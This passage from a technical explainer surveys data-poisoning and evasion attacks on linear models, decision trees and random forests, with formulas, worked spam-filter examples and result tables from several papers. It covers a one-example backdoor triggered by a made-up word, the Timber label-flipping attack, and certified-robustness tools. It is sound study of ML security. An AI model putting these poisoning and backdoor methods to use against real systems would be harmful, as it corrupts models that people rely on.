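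The only remaining difficulty is a few products of two unknowns for each false example. A solver can handle these by enclosing each product between straight-line limits and repeatedly splitting the ranges of the unknowns, provided those ranges start out finite. Costa and colleagues proved that they do. For N training examples, true and false together, the weight vector is always shorter than √(N ln 2/(2λ)). With 205 true and 10 false examples and λ = 1, its length stays below 8.7 whatever features the attacker chooses. The rewritten problem has exactly the same solutions as the original.

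The experiments used eight two-class datasets, with 30% of each for training and the rest for testing. The attacker added examples equal in number to between 5% and 20% of the clean training set, with labels alternating between the two classes. To measure the damage, Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary local search from five random starting points and kept the best result. They then ran a global solver for up to an hour per problem to find an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause.

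| Dataset | Fall in test accuracy, 5% added | Fall in test accuracy, 20% added | Gap between best attack found and upper limit, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 26.0 points | 26.7 points | 6% |
| Banknotes | 13.2 points | 28.7 points | 18% |
| US colleges | 14.4 points | 18.5 points | 23% |
| Breast cancer | 1.4 points | 9.9 points | 62% |
| Stock market | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 4% |

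The last column applies to the loss on the training data, not to accuracy. For breast cancer, an attack might exist that causes up to 62% more loss than the best one found. None of the 128 solver runs closed the gap between the best attack found and the upper limit, so the attacks found may not be the worst possible. The new formulation gave tighter limits than the direct one in all 32 combinations of dataset and attack size, though the improvement was negligible on the stock market data. Its limits also depend on small numerical tolerances in the solver.

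On the spam data, almost all the fall in accuracy came with the first 5%, but the loss on the training data kept rising, from about 908 to 998, as the attacker added more. The attacker was maximising log loss, which continues to grow when wrong predictions become more confident. Costa and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a classifier that gives every input the same answer. It fell close to zero once the attacker added 10% to the spam data or 15% to the college data.

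Searching for an attack usually took less than a second, and about 68 seconds in the slowest case. The attacks may be somewhat stronger than realistic ones, because the attacker could choose feature values that can't occur in reality, such as a fractional value for a score that is always a whole number.

### Why some datasets resist

The clean model predicted the direction of the stock market correctly only 51% of the time, so the attacker had almost no predictive power to remove. The stock market figures therefore don't show that the data is robust. Costa and colleagues suggested several explanations for the other results but did not test them.

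How much an attack changes predictions depends partly on how far the clean scores lie from zero. Lowering every score by 1 changes the prediction for an email with a score of 0.5 but not for one with a score of 3. The effect also depends on how easily the weights move, which depends on H and on the gradients that the permitted false examples can supply. The range of permitted features also matters, as the false email at 84 illustrates. Even with features between 0 and 1, an attacker may be able to combine values that never occur together in true examples.

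The ridge penalty complicates comparisons between datasets. Costa and colleagues used λ = 1 with a loss summed over examples, so the penalty mattered less in larger training sets. They also cite a 2021 study of logistic regression in which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let λ adjust during the attack. λ increased with the number of false examples, which limited the model's instability but pushed its weights towards zero.

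Earlier attacks on image classifiers did much less damage. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested a logistic regression that distinguishes the ten handwritten digits by adding false examples equal to 3% of its training set. Swapping labels by a fixed rule reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%, and the best optimised attacks reduced it to 89.6%. The researchers also found that two older attacks, at the same 3% rate, were less effective on larger training sets. Attacks that severely damage a model trained on a few hundred examples may therefore do less harm to one trained on tens of thousands.

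### How many labels protect one prediction?

In a targeted attack, a loan applicant might falsify just enough past records for the lender's model to approve the application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how many labels such an attacker has to flip. They assume the attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not which loss or training procedure.

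They define a training set's robustness with respect to a test input as the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip so that, after the flips, some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. Finding this number is equivalent to finding the linear classifier that gives the test input the chosen label and disagrees with the fewest original labels. The attacker then flips those labels.

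A very small number of false labels can change a linear classifier's prediction. In a set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, Gupta and colleagues found a test image of a 0 that a linear classifier can classify as a 4 if an attacker relabels just two training images of 0s. For some other digits, relabeling one image is enough.

#### Why the exact number is hard to find

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robustness is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. They prove this by converting a well-known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. The task in vertex cover is to find the smallest set of towns on a map such that every road ends in at least one of them.

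A training set can represent a map of towns and roads, with one feature per town and one extra feature. Each town is a negative example in which only its own feature is 1. Each road is a positive example in which only the features of its two towns and the extra feature are 1. The attacker wants the classifier to label a test input with only the extra feature as negative, so that feature must have a negative weight. If neither town on a road has a flipped label, their weights must also be negative, which gives the road a negative score despite its positive label. For every road, the attacker must therefore flip the label of the road or of at least one of its towns. Flipping a road is never better than flipping one of its towns, so the smallest attack has as many flips as there are towns in the smallest vertex cover, the smallest set that includes at least one town on every road. If three towns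 are all connected to each other, the attacker needs two flips.

This argument works only if the classifier has no bias term, but the paper's definition of a linear classifier includes one. With a bias of −1 and a weight of 0.9 for every feature, each town and the test input score −0.1 and each road scores 1.7, so all labels fit without any flips, whatever the map looks like. The problem is still hard with a bias, because computing the robustness for both labels would also give the fewest disagreements that any linear classifier can achieve, which is NP-hard to find. Every classifier gives the test input one label or the other, so this minimum is the smaller of the two robustness values.

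#### Lower and upper limits

For small datasets, an integer program gives the exact answer. With labels of 1 and −1, it chooses the weights w, the bias b and a number δᵢ for each training example, which is 1 if the attacker flips that label and 0 otherwise. It minimises Σδᵢ under these conditions:

- yₜ(w·xₜ + b) ≥ ε, so the test input gets the desired label yₜ
- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ ε, so the classifier agrees with every label the attacker leaves alone
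- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − M(1 − δᵢ) ≤ −ε, so it disagrees with every original label the attacker flips

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and M is a large number (1,000 in the experiments) that makes whichever of the last two conditions doesn't apply non-binding.

To get a lower limit for larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues divide the training set at random into groups, solve the program for each group and add up the results. The best classifier for the whole set disagrees with at least as many labels in each group as that group's own best classifier does, so the sum never exceeds the true number. To get an upper limit, they add more copies of the test input than there are training examples, all with the desired label, and train a linear classifier on the result. If it gives the test input that label, the number of original labels it disagrees with is an upper limit. They repeat this ten times and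 keep the lowest result.

They applied both methods to 15 datasets. The table shows averages over all test inputs for six of these datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on data with the flips from the upper limit gave the test input the desired label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit as share of training set | Success after retraining |
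|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Essays (BERT) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Film reviews (word counts) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 25% | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 32% | 93% |

These datasets include the lowest and highest average upper limits, about 1% and 32% of the training set. The lower limits averaged less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, which is almost no help in judging how safe a prediction is. But on the census data, the lower limit was above 500 flips for 5% of the test inputs, even though it was zero for more than half of them.

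Dividing the data probably explains many of the zeros. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels in a group that has no more examples than features. The version of the film reviews that uses BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers, has 768 features. Even with 20 groups, the fewest Gupta and colleagues used, each group would have only 346 of the 6,920 examples, so an average lower limit of zero is not surprising.

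#### What the definition leaves out

The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, not that training would find it. On the digits, retraining gave the attacker's label only 17% of the time, because the learning algorithm often produced a different classifier. The two flips that can change a prediction from 0 to 4 therefore don't do so reliably.

The definition can also make an attack look harder than it is, because it requires the classifier to fit every label, while real training tolerates errors. In the one-feature spam example, suppose the attacker wants an email at 1.5 to pass as legitimate. Any linear classifier that does this disagrees with at least 34 of the 100 labels, so the robustness is 34. But even without an attack, every linear classifier disagrees with at least 24 labels. Logistic regression classifies the email as legitimate after only 13 flips, all of them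 spam emails at 2. A high number such as the 32% for loans may therefore partly reflect how badly straight boundaries fit the data.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their method with IP-relabel, published by Yang, Xu and Yu in 2023, which uses influence estimates and requires knowledge of the victim's model and loss. On the film reviews with word counts, IP-relabel found attacks that flipped an average of 67 labels, compared with the upper limit of 1,758. After retraining, 61% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 99% for Gupta and colleagues' method. IP-relabel found an attack for every test input on only two datasets, and for only 8% of the digits.

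Even so, a small set of decisive labels can help someone challenge a decision. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a person who gets an unfavourable result could check whether any of the labels that may have caused it are wrong.

### A backdoor from one example

The false email at 84 neutralised the filter on its own, but the attacker had to know the training set to calculate where to place it. In 2024, Hoang showed that an attacker with such knowledge can use one example to steer linear or logistic regression to a model of their choice. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can also plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen any of the training data.

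Their result for classifiers covers a linear model without a bias term that minimises

½|w|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

The second part is the two-class form of the hinge loss, with labels of 1 and −1. C determines how much the loss counts compared with the penalty on the weights.

The attack is easiest to follow if the attacker knows a direction in which the true data is always zero, such as a pixel that is always black or a word that never occurs. Suppose that a positive score means "legitimate", that C is 1, and that the attacker sends one email labelled "legitimate" containing only the made-up word "zorblat", written twice. No other email affects this word's weight v, so training minimises ½v² + max(0, 1 − 2v). The result is v = 0.5, which gives the false email a score of exactly 1. If all ordinary scores lie between −5 and 5, adding "zorblat" ten times to any spam email raises its score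 by 5, so the filter accepts it. A filter trained without the false email would give the word a weight of zero, and adding it would not change the score.

In general, a false example of length r in an unused direction plants the backdoor if r is greater than 1/√C. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the poisoned and clean models then make identical predictions on ordinary inputs. The owner would therefore see no difference, however much true mail they tested the filter on.

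If no unused direction is available, the attacker picks a direction at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given training example, so the true examples have little say over the weight in that direction. Let R be the length of the longest true example, n their number, and τ a limit on the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and every true example. Together, the true examples can pull against the false one with a force of at most CnτR, while the false example pulls with a force of Cr. For its score to reach 1, r must satisfy Cr(r − nτR) > 1, which gives

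r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

If τ is zero, this is again 1/√C. The attacker adds a trigger to an input, equal to B times the false example, where B is the largest score the model gives any ordinary input. The attacker therefore has to know R, n, C, B and the learning algorithm, but doesn't need to know any individual example.

The required length can be very large. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels each, there is a more than 90% chance that a random direction has a cosine below about 0.14 with every image. In that case, the formula requires a false example more than 140 times as long as the longest true one, and the length grows with the size of the training set. A poisoning rate of one in a thousand is therefore a poor measure of how conspicuous the attack is. In experiments, much shorter examples were enough, and on a set of spam emails neither the false example nor the trigger was longer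 than the longest true email.

The proof doesn't cover logistic regression, but the same mechanism applies. If the made-up word occurs in no other email, a model without a bias, trained using log loss and a ridge penalty of λ = 1, gives the word a weight of 0.34, so the spammer would have to add it 15 times instead of ten. Peinemann and colleagues extended their result to linear regression, where the attacker also has to query the poisoned model to calibrate the trigger. They didn't examine whether sanitisation would catch the false example.

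## How can false labels distort decision trees and random forests?

A single extreme point can tilt a regression line, but no training example has that kind of leverage in a decision tree. A split such as "does 'prize' occur more than once?" sends an email with 84 occurrences down the same branch as an email with two, and each email then counts as one vote in its leaf. False labels can still harm a tree by changing the majority label in a leaf or by changing which split the training algorithm chooses.

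### Changing a leaf's majority

If a leaf holds m examples with the majority label and s with the other label, an attacker must flip more than (m − s)/2 of the majority labels to reverse the leaf's prediction. One flip is enough for a leaf with six spam emails and five legitimate ones, while a leaf with 11 spam emails and no legitimate ones requires six flips.

Random flips rarely change six labels in the same leaf, but an attacker can choose six labels there to flip. The table compares random and targeted flips for leaves whose examples all belong to one class. The last column is calculated for a training set of 1,000 examples and an attacker who can flip 100 labels.

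| Examples in the leaf | Chance that random flips at a 10% rate reverse the leaf | Flips an attacker needs | Share of the training set in leaves that 100 chosen flips can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3 | 16.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 6 | 17.6% |

Larger leaves almost eliminate the damage from random label flips, but they increase the damage from flips that an attacker chooses. By flipping slightly more than half the labels in a large leaf, the attacker controls the prediction for every input that reaches it. When each leaf holds only one training example, each flip affects only the inputs that reach that leaf.

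These figures apply only if the leaves stay the same. If some feature separates the flipped examples from the others, the algorithm may split the leaf again, and the false prediction then applies only to inputs on the flipped side. Owners often limit a tree's depth or set a minimum leaf size to prevent overfitting, which also prevents this extra split.

### Changing which split wins

The algorithm picks the split with the highest information gain. For a set D that a split divides into L and R, the gain is

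G = H(D) − (|L|/|D|)·H(L) − (|R|/|D|)·H(R),

where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the label entropy and p is the share of positive examples. Only the number of positive and negative examples on each side matters. A single flip can therefore affect a split's gain in just four ways, because the flipped example is either positive or negative and lies on either the left or the right.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, give an example in which the best split has a gain of 0.16, and flipping one label changes it to 0.05, 0.44, 0.31 or 0.07, depending on the label. A set of 11 training emails reproduces these figures. Five contain "prize" (four spam, one legitimate) and six do not (two spam, four legitimate), so splitting on "prize" gives a gain of 0.165.

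Now suppose the algorithm could also split on whether an email contains a link. Seven emails do (five spam, two legitimate) and four do not (one spam, three legitimate). This split has a gain of 0.150, so the algorithm chooses "prize", which has a slightly higher gain. The table shows what happens if the attacker flips one label.

| Email whose label the attacker flips | Number of such emails | Gain from "prize" | Gain from link | Split chosen |
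|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.165 | 0.150 | "prize" |
| Spam with "prize" and a link | 4 | 0.052 | 0.072 | link |
| Spam with a link only | 1 | 0.311 | 0.072 | "prize" |
| Spam with neither | 1 | 0.311 | 0.445 | link |
| Legitimate with "prize" only | 1 | 0.445 | 0.033 | "prize" |
| Legitimate with a link only | 2 | 0.072 | 0.274 | link |
| Legitimate with neither | 2 | 0.072 | 0.033 | "prize" |

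Seven of the 11 possible label flips change the split. Suppose the tree is limited to one split and the attacker relabels a spam email that has both "prize" and a link. The algorithm then splits on links instead of "prize". Predictions change from spam to legitimate for emails with "prize" and no link, and from legitimate to spam for emails with a link and no "prize". If the tree had kept its old split, no prediction would have changed, because the "prize" leaf would still have had a spam majority of three to two.

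However, the flip does not increase the overall error. Measured against the true labels, both trees misclassify three of the 11 emails. A single flip can usually change a split only if two candidate splits were almost equally good, so the replacement tends to be about as accurate as the original. Later splits can also repair the change. With a second split, both trees classify an email as spam only if it has both "prize" and a link. One flip may thus be enough for a targeted attack on an email with "prize" and no link, but an attacker who wants to raise the overall error has to find many flips that together do harm.

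### How Timber searches for harmful flips

Without a useful gradient, the attacker has to find damaging label flips by trial and error. Calzavara and colleagues describe their attack, Timber, as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. It builds on a simpler greedy attack that tries flipping each label in turn, trains a new tree each time, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats this until the budget of flips runs out. With 5,000 training examples and a budget of 500 flips, the greedy attack may have to train 2.5 million trees.

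Timber avoids most of that work by finding out in advance which parts of the tree a flip could affect. A training example is stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's split unchanged. In the table above, the legitimate email with "prize" is stable and the four spam emails with both features are not. Timber proceeds as follows:

1. Train a tree on the current data. At each node, calculate every candidate split's gain after each of the four possible flips, and record which examples are stable.
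2. For each example, follow its path down from the root to the first node at which it is not stable. Flip the label, retrain only the part of the tree from that node downwards, and measure the accuracy.
3. Keep the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and start again with the altered data.

The first step adds little work, because the training algorithm already counts the examples on each side of every candidate split. The second step reduces the work, because one flip rarely changes the best split in a root node with thousands of examples, so most flips require retraining only lower parts of the tree. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a tree trained on 1,000 examples. A flip invalidates a split that only 400 of them reach, so the retraining uses only those 400.

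In a faster version, called TES, the attacker starts with the examples whose label flips need the least retraining and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy. For a random forest, the attacker records the stable examples in each tree separately, averages the expected amount of retraining over the trees and judges each flip by the accuracy of the whole forest.

Timber always finds the same flips as the plain greedy attack, so it can also miss flips that do damage only in combination. Reversing a leaf of 11 spam emails takes six flips, and the first five may not change any prediction. Because both attacks evaluate one flip at a time, they can overlook that leaf. If no flip lowers the accuracy, Timber makes the one that raises it least, since this may make a harmful flip possible later. The damage it causes is therefore a lower bound on what the best choice of flips could do.

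### What a forest's vote protects against

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the training set, called a bootstrap sample, and a given false label appears in about 63% of these samples. With n training examples, a sample misses a given one with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. In a forest of 100 trees, the chance that a false label reaches half of them or fewer is below 1%. Some samples contain the same false label several times, so the average poisoning rate in a tree's sample equals the rate in the full training set.

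The vote helps only if the trees make different mistakes. If each of 15 trees had a 10% chance of misclassifying a certain input and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 0.003% of the time. At the opposite extreme, every tree trained on one particular example gives the input that example's label. If that label is false, about 63% of the trees predict it and it wins the vote. Real forests fall between these extremes. Much of their protection comes from the random choice of features at each split, which causes different trees to group an input with different training examples.

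Smaller samples would also help. If each tree's sample were a fifth the size of the training set, a given false label would reach 18% of the trees, and the rest could outvote them. But no sampling scheme helps much if an attacker has falsified most of the labels in some region of the data, because most trees' samples will then contain mostly false labels there.

### Forests under random flips

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at random in four datasets, each first balanced so that its two classes were about equally common. They compared an ordinary forest with a vote of up to 21 forests, each trained on a separate part of the data. The table gives test accuracies for three of the datasets, averaged over five runs, with poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set.

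| Dataset | One forest, no flips | One forest, 10% | One forest, 20% | One forest, 35% | 21 forests, no flips | 21 forests, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 76.3% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Spam emails | 94.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Musk molecules | 91.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 88.2% | 81.4% |

With unlimited data, uniform random flips at any of these rates would leave a flexible two-class model's predictions unchanged, but the ordinary forest lost about 17 to 23 percentage points at a rate of 35%. Fully grown trees have small leaves, where false labels often form the majority. Because the trees share most of their false labels, averaging their predictions does not cancel all of the resulting errors.

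The vote of 21 forests did much better, even though each part of the data was still about 35% poisoned, because each false label reached only one forest and the forests' mistakes overlapped less. The drawback is that each forest learns from less data. On the spam emails, each of the 21 forests had only about 138 training examples, and before any attack their vote was almost five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary forest. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ordinary forest was still more accurate than the 21 forests (91.7% versus 90.5%), but a vote of three forests was more accurate than either, at 93.1%.

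Anisetti and colleagues also tried altering features instead of labels. They set values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside their normal range. Forests were almost insensitive to all three changes. Extreme values help the attacker little because a split depends only on which side of its threshold a value falls.

### What Timber did to small forests

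Chosen flips are more harmful at realistic rates. Calzavara and colleagues tested the Timber attack on forests trained on four datasets, flipping up to 10% of all training labels, which they consider the most a realistic attacker could manage. Their attacker knew the training data and the model's settings, and flipped only positive labels.

On Spambase, a spam email dataset, Timber reduced a forest's accuracy from 94% to 81% by flipping 10% of the labels. In 2022, Anisetti and colleagues flipped labels at random on the same data at the same rate, which reduced a forest's accuracy by about three percentage points. Their experiment also differed in other ways, since they had balanced the classes and flipped labels in both classes. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of their results because the flips were so ineffective at these rates.

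The next table gives F1 scores on the test data for a poisoning rate of 10%. It also shows how much of the positive class the attacker had to mislabel. This share is calculated from the class sizes, using the reported accuracies and F1 scores to infer which class is positive.

| Dataset | Positive examples mislabelled | F1 before the attack | F1 after Timber | F1 after TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
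| Wine | about 40% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Spambase | about 25% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer | about 16% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Musk molecules | about 65% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Because all the flips fall in one class, a 10% rate gives false labels to more than 10% of that class. The Musk result is the weakest evidence that Timber chooses its flips well, because once more than half of a class has false labels, even random flips within it should make a flexible model stop predicting that class. An older black-box method, which chooses its flips by an entropy score without using the model, already reduced F1 on this dataset to 0.49.

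The Wine result is better evidence. If an attacker flipped a random 40% of the positive examples, the two-class threshold formula would put the new decision threshold at a true probability of about 0.83. The classes in this dataset are easy to separate, so most positive examples should lie well above that threshold and still be classified correctly. With Timber's flips, accuracy fell from 99% to 86%. Together with the F1 score of 0.58, this implies that the forest missed almost three in five positive examples and raised hardly any false alarms. The arithmetic for leaves suggests that the same number of flips could have done more damage, since an attacker who falsified just over half the labels in each targeted leaf could reverse the predictions for about 80% of the class.

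TES was usually weaker than Timber, as expected, because it accepts the first harmful flip it finds. However, TES did more damage than Timber on the Musk data, which can happen because neither attack searches for the best combination of flips.

The time saved by partial retraining varied widely. Each attack ran on 16 parallel threads with a limit of ten hours.

| Dataset | Plain greedy attack | Timber | Greedy attack with early stopping | TES |
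|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Breast cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

On the Wine data, label flips often changed splits near the root, so most of the tree had to grow again each time. On the breast cancer data, which has only 569 examples, tracking the stable examples took more time than it saved. Even the slowest successful run finished within a few hours, so computing time is not much of an obstacle at this scale.

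All these forests had only 7 to 15 trees, and Calzavara and colleagues trained them without bootstrap sampling, so every false label reached every tree instead of the usual 63% of trees. A standard forest with hundreds of trees might resist somewhat better, although the sampling argument is no reason to expect a large difference. Retraining hundreds of trees for each candidate flip would also make the attack slower.

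### What two defences recovered

Calzavara and colleagues then applied two general-purpose defences to the poisoned data. The nearest-neighbour defence relabels training examples whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, and the bagging defence takes a vote among forests trained on small subsets of the data. For each defence, they chose the settings with the highest F1 on validation data, which favours the defender.

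| Dataset | Before the attack | After Timber | With nearest-neighbour defence | With bagging defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Musk molecules | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

On average across the four datasets and both attacks, each defence raised F1 by about 0.15 but left it 0.16 to 0.17 below its original level. The breast cancer model recovered almost completely. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95 on clean data.

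The Musk data shows the limits of both methods. If about 65% of the positive examples have false labels, a positive example's neighbours are likely to be mislabelled too, so relabelling by majority may confirm the false labels. In small random subsets, about 65% of the positive examples would also be mislabelled on average. The attacks were also designed against an undefended forest. An attacker who expected one of these defences could look for label flips that still work against it, for example by concentrating them so that the false labels form a local majority.

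### Proving that a tree's prediction cannot change

A failed attack doesn't show that a prediction is safe, because a better attack might succeed. For single trees, we can sometimes prove that no attack up to a given size would work. The obvious method is to train a tree on every training set the attacker could have started from and check that they all make the same prediction. This takes 92 trees if an attacker may have added up to two of 13 training examples, but about 10²³ trees if the attacker may have added up to ten of 1,000.

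*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that covers all these cases in one calculation by using ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose an input reaches a leaf with seven white examples and two black ones, and an attacker may have added any two examples to the training set. If both false examples are white, white's share of the genuine examples is 5/7, or about 0.71. If both are black, it is 1. The share is between 0.71 and 1 in every case, so the leaf predicts "white" whatever the attacker did.

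Antidote treats the choice of split the same way. It calculates the range of possible scores for every candidate split, keeps each split that could be the best, and follows the input through all of them. If every leaf the input could reach gives the same prediction, that prediction is proven stable. Antidote only has to examine the paths this one input could take.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 13,007 training examples and trees of depth 2, which classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. For 38 of 100 test images, Antidote proved that the prediction would be the same even if an attacker had contributed up to 64 of the training examples, or about 0.5%. Each proof took about 13 minutes on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. The outcome for the other 62 images is unknown, because the ranges are deliberately wide and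 a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists.

Computation time grows quickly with tree depth. On a simpler black-and-white version of the images, again with 64 false examples, the average rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. With the original greyscale images, every test at depth 3 exceeded the one-hour limit.

These proofs cover data injection but not label flipping, which is harder to withstand. Removing an added example takes one vote from its label, while reversing a flip also gives that vote to the other label. In a leaf with four spam emails and one legitimate email, removing two added spam emails leaves a spam majority of two to one, but correcting two labels that were flipped to spam leaves a legitimate majority of three to two.

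Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the method to flips. If a leaf holds N examples, c of them with a given label, up to l flips can move that label's share anywhere between (c − l)/N and (c + l)/N, within the limits of 0 and 1. In the example of the 11 emails, if the attacker has one flip, either "prize" or link may be the best split, so a proof has to allow for both. An email with both features reaches either a leaf where four of the five emails are spam or one where five of the seven are. One flip lowers these shares to 3/5 or 4/7 at worst, so the email is certain to be classified as spam. No such proof exists for an email with "prize" and no link, because the two splits give it different labels.

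The next table shows the share of test inputs for which Meyer and colleagues proved that the prediction would stay the same no matter which labels an attacker flipped, up to the stated share of the training set.

| Dataset | Training examples | Tree depth | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
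| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Income | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory |

For the drug data, 0.4% is only five labels and 1% is about 13. These guarantees are far too small to cover an attack on the scale of Timber's, and the trees are much simpler than those in most forests. That simplicity may explain the sudden fall from 92.1% to 7.1%. A tree with one split gives the same prediction to every input in a leaf, so large groups of inputs tend to lose their guarantee together.

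How cleanly the best split separates the classes seems to matter more than the size of the dataset. COMPAS, which contains records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, had the least clean split and the lowest rates of provably stable predictions. With an attacker able to change 0.4% of the labels, Meyer and colleagues could prove that the prediction would stay the same for 50.4% of the White women in the COMPAS test data but for none of the Black people. When they altered the training data at random, more predictions also changed for Black people, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from the method's imprecision.

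A proof of this kind guarantees only that a prediction is stable. The method would also certify a wrong label if the tree gave it to someone under every possible version of the training data.

### Boosted trees

Many people with tabular data use gradient-boosted trees instead of a random forest. Boosting trains the trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Flipping one label in a random forest affects each tree separately, so Timber can work out the consequences tree by tree. In a boosted model, the flip may change a leaf of the first tree and with it the prediction for every training example in that leaf. The second tree then has different errors to correct for all of those examples, and the changes carry on through the later trees.

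Boosting undermines both of Timber's shortcuts. Later trees fit numerical errors instead of two labels, so flipping a label no longer has just four possible effects on a split. Retraining one branch of one tree isn't enough, because every later tree may need to change. Calzavara and colleagues therefore leave boosted trees to future work. Planning an attack on boosted trees takes more computation, but that doesn't in itself protect them. An attacker can still try flips one at a time and retrain the whole model after each, or plan them on a surrogate such as a random forest. Long and Servedio's theorem also shows that even random flips can ruin some boosted models, if the rules they combine are simple enough.

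## How do altered inputs fool a model trained on clean data?

Evasion works because a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs while its decision boundary lies close to many of them. The attacker looks for a small change that moves one input across the boundary. A formula gives the smallest such change for a linear model, but for a forest the attacker has to search for it.

### The shortest way across a straight boundary

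A linear classifier changes its answer when the score z = w·x + b crosses zero. If an attacker adds δ to the input x, the score changes by w·δ.

Suppose the attacker wants to keep the change short in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. A change of length d alters the score by at most d·√(Σw²), and it achieves this only if it points directly along the weights or directly against them. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

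|z| / √(Σw²).

Suppose instead that the perturbation budget lets every feature move by up to ε. The attacker then moves each feature by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and the score changes by ε·Σ|w|. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is

|z| / Σ|w|.

With weights (2, −1), no bias and the input (1, 1), the score is 1. The table gives the smallest change under three distances, with the names researchers use for them.

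| Distance | Smallest change | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (L2) | 1/√5 = 0.447 | (0.6, 1.2) |
| Largest change in any feature (L∞) | 1/3 = 0.333 | (0.667, 1.333) |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 1/2 = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |

All three altered inputs have a score of exactly zero, so even a tiny further step in the same direction changes the model's prediction. A fourth distance, L0, is the number of features the attacker changes.

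Evasion is easier when a model has many features, because tiny changes add up. For example, a classifier of 28 × 28 images might have 784 weights of size 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel by 0.05 moves the score by only 0.0025, but an attacker who changes every pixel by that amount, always pushing the score the same way, moves it by 1.96. That is enough to lower a probability from 0.73 to 0.28. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.07. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size.

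Which model is safer depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a second classifier has a single weight of 1.4 and ignores every other pixel. If both classifiers give an image a score of 1, its Euclidean distance to either boundary is 0.71. If every pixel may change by the same amount, the attacker needs a change of 0.026 per pixel against the first classifier but 0.71 against the second. Under L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, the first classifier is safer because the total must reach 20 instead of 0.71. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found that a logistic regression with a lasso penalty was significantly easier to evade than one with a ridge penalty, which they attribute to large weights on a few pixels.

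### Several classes and numerical outputs

A linear model with several classes has a boundary between every pair of them. If it predicts class a, the Euclidean distance from the input to the boundary with class k is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of w_a − w_k. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer picks the class with the smallest distance, which isn't always the one with the second-highest score. The table shows a toy digit classifier with two features and no biases that classifies the input (1, 1) as a 7.

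| Class | Weights | Score at (1, 1) | Distance to the boundary with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (2, 1) | 3 | – |
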